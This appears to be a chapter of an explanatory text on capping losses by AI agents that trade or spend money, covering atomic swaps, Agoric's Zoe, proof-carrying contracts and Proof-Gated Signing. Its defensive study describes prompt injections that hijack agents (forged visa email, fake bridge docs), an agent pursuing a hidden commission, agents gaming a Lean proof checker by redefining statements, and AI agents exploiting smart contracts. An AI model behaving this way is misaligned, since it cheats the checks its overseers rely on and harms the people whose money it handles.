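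Congestion is one cause. Each block of transactions has limited room, and van der Meyden points out that transactions filling a block prevent other actions, which is a particular problem for contracts with deadlines. Suppose the café's program sends the secret to the dollar contract on Tuesday afternoon, but the blockchain is too busy to process the claim before noon on Wednesday. The trader can then take back the 300 dollar tokens while keeping the 275 euro tokens. The program can reduce this risk by claiming immediately and offering a higher fee if the claim doesn't go through. A longer gap between the deadlines also helps, but it locks up the trader's money for longer.

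The party that creates the secret faces a different danger if it claims its payment close to the deadline, because others can see the secret in the claim before the blockchain has confirmed it. If the trader sends the secret at 11:59 on Tuesday and the claim arrives too late, the café can take back its euros and also use the secret to collect the dollars. When the café's side creates the secret, its program should refuse to reveal it close to the deadline.

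Some newer swaps avoid hashed timelock contracts so that they can work on blockchains with only basic features. Ni, Tian and Xu's *Warning! Timeout T Cannot Protect You From Losing Coins* identifies a flaw in several of these designs. After the deadline, the depositor can take a refund, but the recipient can still claim the tokens. An attacker waits for the honest party to request a refund, then immediately submits a claim for the same tokens, and the blockchain can accept only one of the two. On a network with no delays, the attacker wins about half the time, and then also takes back its own deposit. An attacker who can delay messages wins more often. The paper lists ordinary hashed timelock contracts as resistant to this attack.

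Those contracts are still vulnerable to bribery. After collecting the euros, the trader could pay the people who assemble blocks on the dollar blockchain to ignore the café's claim until noon on Wednesday. *Rapidash*, by Chung, Masserova and colleagues, cites earlier work that found cases on Bitcoin and Ethereum in which a bribe of a few dollars could have gained tens of thousands.

### Newer protocols and formal checks

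Rapidash makes such bribes unprofitable. Its simplest component lets Bob buy a secret from Alice. To get a refund, Bob must publish a secret of his own and then wait. If Alice's secret is already public, anyone who submits both secrets during the wait gets a small part of Bob's deposit, and the contract destroys the rest. Block producers can earn this reward by submitting both secrets themselves, so Bob would have to bribe everyone who produces a block during the wait. Chung and colleagues found that joining two of these contracts does not make a secure swap, so they designed a separate protocol for swaps.

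Singh, Ribeiro and Mandal (2025), in *4-Swap*, combine each side's premium with its main deposit, which keeps the number of transactions at four. They compare their protocol with four others:

| Protocol | Transactions at most | Compensates for a walkout | Resists a party bribing block producers | Resists block producers bribing a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic swap | 4 | No | No | No |
| Xue and Herlihy's premiums | 6 | Yes | No | No |
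| Grief-Free Swap | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Rapidash | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4-Swap | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the five offers all three protections. Rapidash and 4-Swap protect against bribery only if people act in their own financial interest. That protection is weaker than a limit that holds for every counterparty, since a trader who wants to harm the café may be willing to lose money to do it.

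*Probabilistic Atomic Swaps for Bitcoin and Friends* (Gerhart, Taylor and Thyagarajan, 2026) extends atomic swaps by giving up the all-or-nothing outcome. One side pays for a fixed chance of receiving something larger, with odds that neither side can influence. The café's agent could pay 275 euro tokens for a one-in-ten chance of 3,000 dollar tokens, and nine times in ten it would get nothing, even if everyone followed the protocol. These trades look like ordinary payments on the blockchain, so a program guarding the café's wallet would have to check the terms before signing.

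Formal verification can rule out mistakes in the protocol. Van der Meyden used a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, to test a two-party swap between blockchains. The model included parties who cooperated, tried to recover their assets or acted at random. The check took about 17 seconds and confirmed that each cooperating party could always end up with one of the two assets.

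Much of van der Meyden's work was specifying what to check. A program that does nothing would satisfy a requirement that the assets end up either exchanged or back with their owners, so that requirement is too weak. The café must also know in advance how to recover its tokens, because an action that would recover them is no use if finding it means guessing a secret from its hash. Van der Meyden therefore argues that verification has to cover each party's instructions as well as the contract, which for the café means checking the program that carries out its claims and refunds.

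The model was an abstract description rather than the contract's actual code, and it left out network delays, fees and competing transactions. The result therefore shows that the steps are sound if claims arrive on time, but not that the café's claim will arrive on time when the blockchain is congested.

### Ownership, but not delivery or a good price

A completed swap settles only who owns which digital assets. Herlihy's theory assumes that a blockchain records every transfer of value, so in the car example, Alice is sure of getting the title, but the protocol cannot make Carol hand over the keys. If a hotel sold its rooms as tokens, the café's agent could swap 275 euro tokens for a booking token for one night. The swap would ensure that the café's owner got the booking token, but not that the hotel had a room when the owner arrived.

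A swap also doesn't guarantee a good price. If a hijacked agent agreed to sell the café's 275 euro tokens for 3 dollar tokens, the contracts would carry out that trade just as reliably, and by Herlihy's definition the café would have received everything it was due. The program that makes the deposit could refuse such a trade only if the owner had set a minimum price.

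## Offer safety, which ensures the requested goods or a refund

When two sides trade through a contract on one blockchain, they don't need to trust each other, but they do need to trust the contract, which holds both deposits. *Offer Safety* (Sills, 2019), written for the blockchain company Agoric, considers what happens if that contract is faulty or malicious. Agoric's framework, Zoe, addresses this by separating the contract from the tokens. The contract specifies who should receive what, but Zoe holds the tokens and rejects any division that doesn't give each side either what they asked for or a full refund.

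### Faulty contracts and AI attackers

Flaws in contracts can be expensive. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, an application for trading tokens, to steal more than $120 million from its users. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite this theft in their work on SCONE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out such attacks. On simulated copies of the blockchains, the agents attack 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

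In late 2025, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. The models might have read about some of those attacks in training, so a separate analysis covered only contracts that attackers had exploited after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 built working exploits for 19 of these (56%), worth up to $4.6 million, though two contracts accounted for 92% of the money.

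The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's scans cost an average of $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total, so an attacker would barely have profited. Four days after the agents found one of these flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

Models improved quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws that human auditors had found, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. However, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) judged that at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws are not exploitable in practice, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that agents' results at detecting flaws are unstable.

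SCONE-bench gives stronger evidence because it uses contracts that real attackers have robbed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on an updated version with 12 newer cases. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. Twelve is a small sample, and the model had eight attempts at each contract, but a real attacker can also try more than once.

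Repairing contracts is harder for AI agents than attacking them. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real incidents. The best scores were 43.7% for exploiting a flaw whose type and location the agent knew, 37.5% for finding and classifying flaws, and about 24% for repairing them without breaking the contract. Only 153 of the 541 incidents involved a contract designed to let developers replace its code.

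The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) argues in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* that such results are a reason to avoid smart contracts altogether, because "a human process is actually a security feature". Zoe keeps the automation but reduces the amount of code that must be free of flaws.

### The contract proposes and Zoe checks

Suppose the café's coffee roaster sells vouchers as tokens, each good for a kilogram of beans. The café's agent wants to buy ten through a sales contract that a stranger wrote. Following the steps in Agoric's *Zoe Overview*, the purchase would go like this:

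1. The agent sends Zoe $120 in tokens and an offer. The offer has a "give" list ($120), a "want" list (10 vouchers) and a rule for when the café can get out.
2. The roaster sends Zoe 10 vouchers and an offer to sell them for at least $110.
3. Zoe holds both deposits and passes the terms to the contract. The contract receives information about the tokens but never the tokens themselves.
4. The contract matches the two offers and tells Zoe how to divide the deposits.
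5. Zoe checks the division against both offers and updates its records only if the division passes.
6. The contract ends the offers, and Zoe pays both sides.

The same arrangement works for an auction or a more complicated market. The contract's author writes the code that picks the winner, and Zoe handles the deposits and payments. If the author makes a mistake, Zoe still applies its check.

However, Zoe itself must be free of serious flaws, and it holds the deposits for every contract that uses it. Xiao and colleagues found that the value of an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held, not on how complex its code was, which makes a program like Zoe an attractive target. But auditors can concentrate on one reusable program rather than thousands of separate contracts.

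### The rule

For each participant *i*, let *g*ᵢ be what they give, *w*ᵢ what they want and *p*ᵢ the payout that the contract proposes. Zoe accepts the proposal only if, for every participant,

*p*ᵢ ≥ *w*ᵢ or *p*ᵢ ≥ *g*ᵢ,

and if, for each kind of token,

total payouts = total deposits.

Here "≥" means at least as much of every item on the list. Agoric's *Offer Safety* explains that both halves of the first condition can be true at once, so a participant may receive both the goods and a refund. The second condition prevents a contract from creating tokens to satisfy everyone.

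This is how the rule treats some possible divisions of the café's $120 and the roaster's 10 vouchers:

| Café would get | Roaster would get | Zoe's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vouchers | $120 | Accept | Both get what they want |
| 10 vouchers and $10 | $110 | Accept | Both get what they want |
| $120 | 10 vouchers | Accept | Both get a refund |
| 9 vouchers | $120 and 1 voucher | Reject | The café is one voucher short and has no refund |
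| 10 vouchers and $120 | Nothing | Reject | The roaster gets neither payment nor refund |
| 5 vouchers and $60 | 5 vouchers and $60 | Reject | Neither side gets all it wants or a full refund |
| 10 vouchers | $130 | Reject | Nobody deposited the extra $10 |

The rule doesn't determine who gets the $10 difference between the most the café would pay and the least the roaster would accept. The contract's author could join the trade with an empty offer, which any payout satisfies. The contract could then give the café 10 vouchers, the roaster $110 and the author $10, and Zoe would accept this split.

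Offer safety becomes a bound on loss once the owner puts a value on both lists. Write *v*(*g*) for the value to the café of what it gives and *v*(*w*) for the value of what it wants. In the worst case, the café gives up everything on the first list and gets only what is on the second, so

payments made − value received ≤ max{0, *v*(*g*) − *v*(*w*)}.

If each voucher is worth $11 to the café, the café can lose at most $10 on this offer ($120 − $110). A spending limit alone would allow a loss of $120.

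The agent also has less to do than in an atomic swap between two blockchains, where it can lose the café's whole deposit by failing to submit a secret on time. Under Zoe, even if the agent crashed right after making the offer, the contract couldn't take the $120 without providing the vouchers. The remaining danger is that the contract does nothing and the $120 stays locked up.

### Getting the tokens out

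Zoe has a second guarantee, called payout liveness. According to Agoric, once an offer ends, Zoe promptly makes the payout, whatever the contract does next. The contract can end an offer at any time. Zoe also ends every offer if it has to shut the contract down, for example because the contract's code divides by zero or loops forever. When Agoric first announced payout liveness, it had designed this protection against crashes but had not yet built it into its test network.

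The participant may also be able to end the offer, depending on its exit rule:

| Exit rule | When the participant can leave | If the contract keeps running but never acts |
|---|---|---|
| On demand (the default) | At any time, by asking | The tokens stay locked until the participant asks |
| After a deadline | Automatically, at the deadline | The tokens stay locked until the deadline |
| Waived | Never | The tokens stay locked indefinitely |

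A request to leave goes straight to Zoe, so the contract can't block it. The request may arrive just as the contract completes the trade. A bidder who withdraws as an auction closes could therefore get a refund or the item, but either result satisfies the offer.

The default rule suits a person who is watching the trade but is less suitable for an agent that may crash, because then nobody would ask for the money back. The deadline rule needs no action from the agent. Some contracts require a minimum commitment. For example, an auction may accept only items listed for at least a day.

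Waiving the exit is the most dangerous choice, because a contract could then hold the café's money forever without breaking offer safety. The agent writes the exit rule as part of the offer, so an owner who wants a reliable refund needs software that rejects offers without a deadline.

### Offers that protect nothing

Zoe enforces only what the offer contains. According to Agoric's documentation, a participant who leaves the "want" list empty can receive nothing and still count as having got what they wanted. In the formula, any payout is at least as large as an empty *w*, so the first half of the rule is always true. If a prompt injection got the café's agent to offer $600 and ask for nothing, the contract could pass all $600 to the attacker, and Zoe would allow it. A human clerk would probably question such an offer, which is the kind of protection Schneier has in mind.

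Asking for too little is almost as bad. If the café offers $600 and asks for only one voucher, it could lose $589.

A vague request also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the roaster uses the same token for several kinds of coffee. If the café's offer asks only for ten vouchers, ten vouchers for stale decaf would satisfy it. To prevent this, the agent would have to name the coffee and the earliest acceptable expiry date, and the tokens would have to record both.

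The contract can also break its own rules without breaking offer safety. Sills gives the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder should win and pay the second-highest bid. Suppose the café bids $120 for a token that represents a used coffee grinder, two other bidders offer $100 and $90, and the seller will take anything above $80. The café should win and pay $100. But a dishonestly written contract could charge the café the full $120, or refund the café and sell the grinder to the $90 bidder. Zoe would allow both results. In the first case, the café would pay $20 more than the auction's rules allow, though no more than it offered. In the second, it would lose only the chance to buy the grinder.

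### The issuer behind the token

Each token has an issuer that creates it and records who holds it. Zoe compares quantities in the issuer's record. If the café receives 10 vouchers and the roaster then refuses to exchange them for beans, the café loses $120 even though Zoe has kept its guarantee.

Agoric's *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers* explains that Zoe's guarantee is meaningful only if the issuers behave well, and that participants decide for themselves which issuers to rely on. However, a customer who trades only in tokens from honest issuers keeps the full protection, even if other customers of the same contract trade in tokens from a bad one.

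Offers that mix tokens from honest and dishonest issuers are harder to analyse. Suppose the café wants 10 vouchers and a loyalty token, and only the loyalty token's issuer is dishonest. Agoric believed that Zoe would still protect the tokens from honest issuers to some extent, but it had not worked out the exact guarantee. Zoe also did not yet ensure that those tokens would be paid out promptly in these offers.

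The same account describes a more complicated trade, in which Fred pays for a token that is supposed to be an option to buy one asset with another. He has to rely on five issuers and two separate copies of Zoe, possibly on different blockchains, and he has to be right about what the trade's two contracts do. If he has misunderstood only the contracts, Zoe still ensures that when he tries to use the option, he can't lose the second payment without receiving the asset. But the option may be worthless, in which case he has wasted the first payment.

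An honest issuer may also block a token, for example to comply with sanctions. Chainlink's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a tool, released in October 2026, that regularly screens chosen addresses and can act automatically on a company's existing tokens when an address's risk rating changes. If an issuer froze the dollar tokens Zoe was holding, Zoe couldn't refund the café, even though its code was working correctly. An owner can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to a short list of issuers, but no rule inside Zoe can remove it.

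### Limit orders and minimum outputs

Exchanges have long applied a similar idea to prices. A limit order is an instruction to buy at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above one. If nobody accepts that price, the customer keeps the money or the asset.

On many blockchain exchanges, customers trade with a pool of tokens, and the price changes with every trade. The price may therefore change after an agent sends a transaction but before the blockchain processes it. To limit the loss, the agent sets the minimum number of tokens it will accept, and the trade fails if it would return fewer. Suppose the café wants to exchange 275 euro tokens for about 300 dollar tokens and sets a minimum of 297. If the pool would return only 290, the café keeps its euro tokens and pays only the transaction fee.

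This also limits what an attacker can gain by trading ahead of the café. The attacker sees the café's transaction before the blockchain has processed it and buys dollar tokens first, which makes them more expensive. The café then gets fewer dollars for its euros, and the attacker sells at a profit. This can cost the café at most $3 if its minimum is 297, but almost everything if its minimum is zero, which is equivalent to an empty "want" list.

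Offer safety differs from these settings in a few ways:

- **Partial trades.** A limit order can usually fill in parts, since the price stays the same. Under Zoe's rule, 5 vouchers for $60 is unacceptable if the café asked for 10. An agent that would be happy with fewer could make ten separate offers of $12.
- **Who makes the check.** An exchange's own software enforces a limit order or a minimum output, so a flaw in that software can defeat it. Zoe's check is separate from the contract that runs the market.
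- **What the offer can cover.** A limit order concerns the price of one asset, while a "want" list can include several different ones.

The Chia blockchain has offer files, which are something between a limit order and a Zoe offer. According to the documentation for Chialisp, Chia's programming language, an offer file states the assets a person will give and the assets they want in return. The person can publish the file anywhere, and anybody with a suitable wallet can complete the trade.

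All these protections apply to one trade at a time, so small losses can add up. Suppose a hijacked agent repeatedly exchanges the café's $600 for euros and back, losing 1% on each trade. After 100 trades, about $220 would remain, although every trade had met its minimum. The owner can prevent this by counting everything the agent gives against the monthly budget, even if it gets something of similar value in return. One $600 trade would then use up the budget, limiting the loss to $6.

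### Zoe in 2026

Agoric still maintains Zoe, but Zoe is no longer the company's main focus. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, shows an update to Zoe on 8 April 2026. The proposal in Polkachu's *Prop 119* scheduled an upgrade of Agoric's main blockchain for late July. Agoric describes it as mainly a move to a newer version of the underlying blockchain software, and its announcement doesn't mention Zoe. The public documentation of offer safety dates from August 2022.

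Most of the recent activity concerns Ymax, an application that spreads a user's money across financial services on several blockchains. *The Agoric Road Ahead* (Mihailescu, 2025) presents it as the company's first major product on its new platform, and Agoric's *Ymax v0.3.2605-beta1* lists many changes from 2026. Ymax relies on accounts that Agoric's contracts control on other blockchains. Zoe can refund only tokens that it holds, so offer safety doesn't cover money in those accounts.

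The rule doesn't depend on Agoric. A developer could build the same check into an escrow program on another blockchain, as long as the escrow program, rather than the trading contract, held the tokens.

### Who writes the offer

The agent can do most harm to a trade before Zoe accepts an offer with a deadline, because it chooses what to give, what to want, which issuers to accept and when to leave. It can do little further harm to that trade afterward. If the agent can write any offer it likes, the worst-case loss is everything in its wallet, the same as without offer safety.

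The owner can take some of these choices away from the agent. Software outside the agent could check each offer before the wallet signs it and allow only those that:

- ask for at least one voucher for every $12 they give;
- name the roaster's current vouchers for the café's usual beans;
- pay with a dollar token from an issuer that the owner has approved;
- end automatically within 24 hours.

A hijacked agent could still buy 50 vouchers with the whole $600. The price would be fair, but many of the vouchers would be worthless to the café if they expired before it could use 50 kilograms of beans. The owner therefore also needs a quantity limit, such as 15 vouchers a month.

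These checks are possible because the owner knows which beans the café needs and roughly what they cost. If the owner instead asks the agent to spend $100 on a leaving present that a barista will love, the agent has to write the "want" list itself, and Zoe would enforce that list whether or not the barista liked the present.

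## Requiring a proof before each action

The owner's software could check the café agent's offers with a few fixed rules because every offer had the same form. A longer task mixes payments, emails and bookings, and the principal's limits apply to their combined effect. For such tasks, Ciliberto and colleagues designed proof-carrying contracts, in which the parties agree in advance on conditions that must hold throughout. For each action it requests, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break those conditions. A program outside the agent runs the action only if the proof is valid.

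A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Ciliberto and colleagues use Lean, a programming language built for this purpose. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is routine, so the untrusted agent is left to find it. Necula proposed the same approach for software in 1997, with the supplier attaching a proof that a program is safe and the recipient checking the proof before running the program.

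### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The contract sets three conditions:

- bookings may commit the family to at most €2,000, including fees;
- the passport may go only to the designated consulate;
- every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

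An AI model rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and both sides agree on a fixed model and prompt before signing. The agency's €300 fee sits in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency gets the fee once its agent proves that the hotels have confirmed all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass without this proof, the family gets the €300 back.

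The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the escrow. The agent can book a hotel or send the passport only by asking the Airlock to do so, and it never sees the passport's contents. In the paper's sample session, the agency's agent is not entirely honest:

1. **Rejected.** The agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere for €260 because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking meets the conditions. It requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5.
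2. **Accepted.** Hotel Aurora gets an 8. The agent books the first night for €900, with a proof that the booking keeps to the conditions.
3. **Rejected.** An email that claims to be from the visa office asks for the passport at a new address. The agent tries to send it, but the address isn't the consulate's.
4. **Paid.** The agent claims the fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses. After the agent has booked the other nights and obtained the visa, its proof is valid. The Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family.

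The Airlock blocked the actions involving the commission and the prompt injection because the statements the agent had to prove were false. It did not detect the commission or the injection itself.

The contract caps the family's payments at €2,300. It also protects the passport, which no payment limit could do, so it covers part of the fourth term of loss, damage to things never staked. It does much less to protect the second term, value received. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family recovers its €300, but the contract doesn't cancel the hotels, and the family could owe up to €2,000 for rooms it can't use.

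### What each proof has to establish

Every tool that the agent can use comes with a model, which lists everything that may happen while the tool runs, including errors, timeouts and changes that other people cause. Let *s* be the state of the records before the action, *s*′ a state that the model allows during or after it, and *C* the contract's conditions. The agent must prove that

- the model allows at least one *s*′, and
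- *C*(*s*′) is true for every *s*′ that the model allows.

The agent may see only some of the records, so the proof must hold for every *s* that satisfies the conditions and matches what the agent can see. Without the first requirement, a model could list no outcomes for an action. The claim that all the action's outcomes are safe would then be automatically true, and the agent could run an action that nobody had analysed.

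These requirements often reduce to simple arithmetic. If the family has already committed *b* euros, a booking of up to *q* euros needs a proof that *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000 and that the hotel's rating is at least 7. Hotel Aurora meets both conditions, since 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7. The records count money when the agent commits it, as in the reservation ledger for overlapping payments.

The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote it could substitute an easier one. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a submission could redefine the required statement to mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents did this to cheat a system that accepted Lean proofs.

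Prices and deadlines can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine between the agent's actions. Each time, the routine waits, corrects a problem, or closes the contract if waiting longer could break a condition. The agent specifies how many rounds its proof allows for, and the proof expires after that many. The routine also refunds the escrow at the deadline if the agent has stopped working.

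### The theorem and who answers for its assumptions

The main theorem holds for every agent, however it behaves and whatever proofs it submits. The protections the parties specified hold in the real world at every moment from the contract's start until it closes. The Airlock starts to pay the fee only if the goal has been met, and it begins either payment or termination by the deadline. The argument is by induction, since the contract starts in a state that satisfies its conditions and each permitted action keeps them true. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

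Its assumptions do not require the agent to be honest or competent, but other people have to answer for them. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties record, before signing, who accepts responsibility for each assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. For the travel contract, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Who must vouch for it |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker's developers |
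| The models include everything the tools can do | The tools' developers and the services they use |
| The records stay true of the world | The booking service, the hotels, the payment provider and whoever runs the recording software |
| The conditions imply the safety that the parties want | The family and the agency |
| The agent has no other way to act | The Airlock's operator |

The Airlock must also follow its published procedure, and its control routine must never break a condition itself. Both parties can use remote attestation to verify which version is running. In remote attestation, the computer's hardware certifies what software is loaded on it.

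#### Flaws in the checker

An agent that could get a false statement past the checker could get any action approved. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check, and researchers found serious flaws in it in 2026. Lean (2026) announced on 22 July that Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, had found a way to make the kernel accept any statement. This attack did not work against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

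Six days later, Lean (2026) disclosed a flaw that did work against comparator. Ramana Kumar had revealed it by producing, with AI assistance, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The developers said they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Requiring several independent checkers to accept the same proof reduces this risk, because only one of them needs to be free of flaws. But this isn't complete protection either. A separate checker called nanoda did not share the July flaw, yet Kumar built a proof that exploited both that flaw and a different one in nanoda.

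Errors can also come from software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a flaw in how it splits up text. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) describes two bugs found by testing a file-compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. One was in the software that Lean programs run on, and the other was in a part of the program that didn't validate its input. The Airlock could have similar bugs even if every theorem about it is correct.

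#### Records that stop being true

Each proof is about the records, so it protects the family only while the records match the world. For example, a record of a hotel booking could mean that the hotel sent a confirmation on Monday, which stays true whatever happens later. But it could also mean that the hotel is holding a room, which becomes false if the hotel cancels, even though nothing in the Airlock has changed.

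Authenticating the confirmation shows who sent it, but not that the hotel will honor it. To pay the fee only while the family has rooms, the contract needs a commitment from each hotel to hold the room until a stated time. The Airlock also has to establish that no hold has expired when payment starts, which an earlier clock reading alone cannot do.

The €2,000 limit holds only if the payment provider refuses charges above the limit on each booking. A recorded rating of 8 shows that the agreed AI model gave that answer, but not that the hotel is good.

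#### Other ways for the agent to act

If the agent also had the family's card number, it could spend money without submitting a proof. If the tool models included everything the agent might do with the card, every action would have a possible outcome that broke the budget. No proof would succeed, and the agent could do nothing useful through the Airlock.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore keep all credentials away from the agent and cut off its network access, except to the company that runs its model if the contract allows it. That company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, so the parties have to decide whether it may see private information such as the family's travel plans.

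### What proofs add to permission rules

Rule-based permission systems also check each action before it runs, but they don't require a proof from the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes one called FORGE. It records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. A rule can then block, for example, any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data.

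The researchers tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, with agents whose prompts repeated the user's request. Adding FORGE reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, the typical decision took less than a thousandth of a second.

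*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its contracts list allowed effects, forbidden effects, budgets and permitted disclosures. Prohibitions override permissions.

Both systems can restrict a malicious agent, as long as it can't avoid the check and the system has accurate information about its actions. But somebody has to work out which actions are safe and express that as rules. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the rules do. FORGE can use a language model to translate instructions into rules, but the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so people need to validate it.

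A rule can also be safe but too strict. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a €600 cap on each of the three hotel nights. The total could never exceed €1,800, so the rule protects the €2,000 budget. However, it would reject a €900 night followed by two at €500, even though the €1,900 total is within budget.

A better rule would reject any booking that took the total above €2,000. Enforcing it requires the same calculation that the agent's proof has to contain, so proofs add little protection for a simple budget, and a café that only wants to cap its monthly spending doesn't need them.

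Proofs are more useful when the conditions are complicated. The parties specify what must stay true, and the agent proves that its chosen action is safe in the current situation, so nobody has to write rules for every situation beforehand. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any rule guaranteed to be safe, given the same tool models and visible information, permits only actions that meet their proof requirement. For some conditions, no program can decide in every case whether an action meets this requirement, so any safe automatic rule must reject some actions that an agent could take if it found a proof.

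This flexibility requires somebody to state the conditions formally and model every tool, and the agent has to find a proof for every action. The paper proposes reusable modules to reduce the effort. A developer could prove once that a payment tool records each payment before sending it, and many contracts could then rely on that result. Anyone who combines two modules still has to check that neither makes changes that the other's proof ruled out.

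### Objections to proof-carrying contracts

The formal conditions may not capture what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. The agent could satisfy every condition and still book a useless trip. They suggest using AI agents to draft the conditions, explain them in ordinary language and search for bad outcomes that the conditions would permit. The family could then rule out an absurd trip before signing. This would catch some mistakes, but the search could miss others.

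Hotels might fool the AI model that rates them, just as sellers might fool an AI judge in escrow. The researchers recommend testing the model on misleading examples and limiting repeated requests for a better rating. They leave open how well either measure would work.

An agent may also fail to find a proof before the situation changes, or at all. The reply is that many proofs will involve only arithmetic or a short list of cases, which Lean's existing tools can handle. Agents can also reuse results from the modules and get help from a separate AI system that specialises in proofs, because the checker tests a proof the same way wherever it came from.

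If the search fails, the action doesn't run and the conditions still hold. The failure can still be expensive. An agent that books two nights of a three-night trip and then gets stuck leaves the family with an incomplete trip. That loss is within the €2,000 limit, so it is consistent with the theorem.

The most important gap is that nobody has measured how useful these contracts are on real tasks. The paper gives the design and its proofs, but no trials. It proposes testing whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. Such a test would have to count completed tasks as well as violations, since a system that rejected every action would commit no violations. The theory also covers only one agent under one contract, and the paper leaves subcontractors and agents that share resources to a second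 paper.

### Checking a blockchain transaction before signing it

*Proof-Gated Signing* applies a related idea to a much narrower problem, and this design does have test results. It protects a blockchain wallet from transactions that a misled agent proposes. The agent doesn't have to supply a proof. A guard program, which alone holds the signing key, constructs one for each transaction:

1. The guard tries the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records its effects on the wallet's tokens, its withdrawal permissions and the contracts it owns.
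2. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, looks for token prices within 0.5% of the current ones at which the transaction would break the owner's policy. If it finds any, the guard refuses to sign.
3. The guard sets limits on the result, such as the fewest tokens the wallet must receive. The solver proves that any result within these limits satisfies the policy.
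4. The wallet's smart contract runs the transaction and checks the limits in one atomic step. If the result breaks any of them, the contract cancels the whole transaction.

Apart from payments to approved payees, the policy used in the tests allowed each transaction to lose up to 3% of the value sent plus $25, and limited total losses to $5,000 per session.

The last step is necessary because the blockchain can change after the guard's check. Suppose the agent sells a token whose creator can set a fee on transfers. The creator could raise the fee to 90% after the check. The guard would already have approved the sale based on its simulation, but the smart contract would cancel it because the wallet received too little.

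The evaluation used 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful:

| Defence | Attacks prevented | Legitimate scenarios completed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and payees | 100 of 140 | 100 of 120 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver only | 81 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $855,000 |
| Full Proof-Gated Signing | 131 of 140 | 117 of 120 | $42,000 |

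In 50 of the attacks, something changed after the check. Simulation and the solver alone stopped none of these, while the full system left the attacker with no gain in any of them. Because the same researcher designed the guard and the attacks, the percentages don't predict how the guard would perform against real attackers, but they do show which kinds of attack each defence can stop.

All nine attacks that got through used a series of trades that each lost about 1.8%, within the allowed 3%. The session limit stopped these attacks after they had taken between $4,530 and $4,760. They count as failures in the evaluation, but each loss stayed below the $5,000 the policy allowed. The $5,000 allowance renews, like a daily spending limit, so it doesn't cap a month's losses.

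The study also tested a Claude model as a transaction reviewer. One group of attacks used a contract that the attacker could rewrite after the check. The reviewer approved two of five such transactions when it saw only the proposed steps. When it also saw a simulation, it approved all five, because the simulation had run before the attacker changed the contract.

#### Twenty episodes with AI agents

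In another test, two Claude models, Opus and Haiku, each operated a wallet for ten tasks, six of which contained prompt injections. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a fake exchange but fell for a fake bridge in the documentation. A bridge is a service that takes tokens on one blockchain and provides tokens on another. This one would have sent the deposit to an attacker.

The guard refused both deposits. Its simulation showed tokens leaving the wallet and nothing coming back, a loss far above 3%. In the scripted version of this attack, the AI reviewer approved every deposit it saw, with or without a simulation, because the steps looked exactly like those for a real bridge.

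The guard can't distinguish a genuine bridge from a fake one either. A deposit to either kind takes tokens and returns nothing on the same blockchain, so the guard would refuse both. An owner who wants to use bridges has to give the guard a list of approved ones, and a fake bridge that gets onto the list will receive the money.

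## Collateral and insurance for losses a limit cannot prevent

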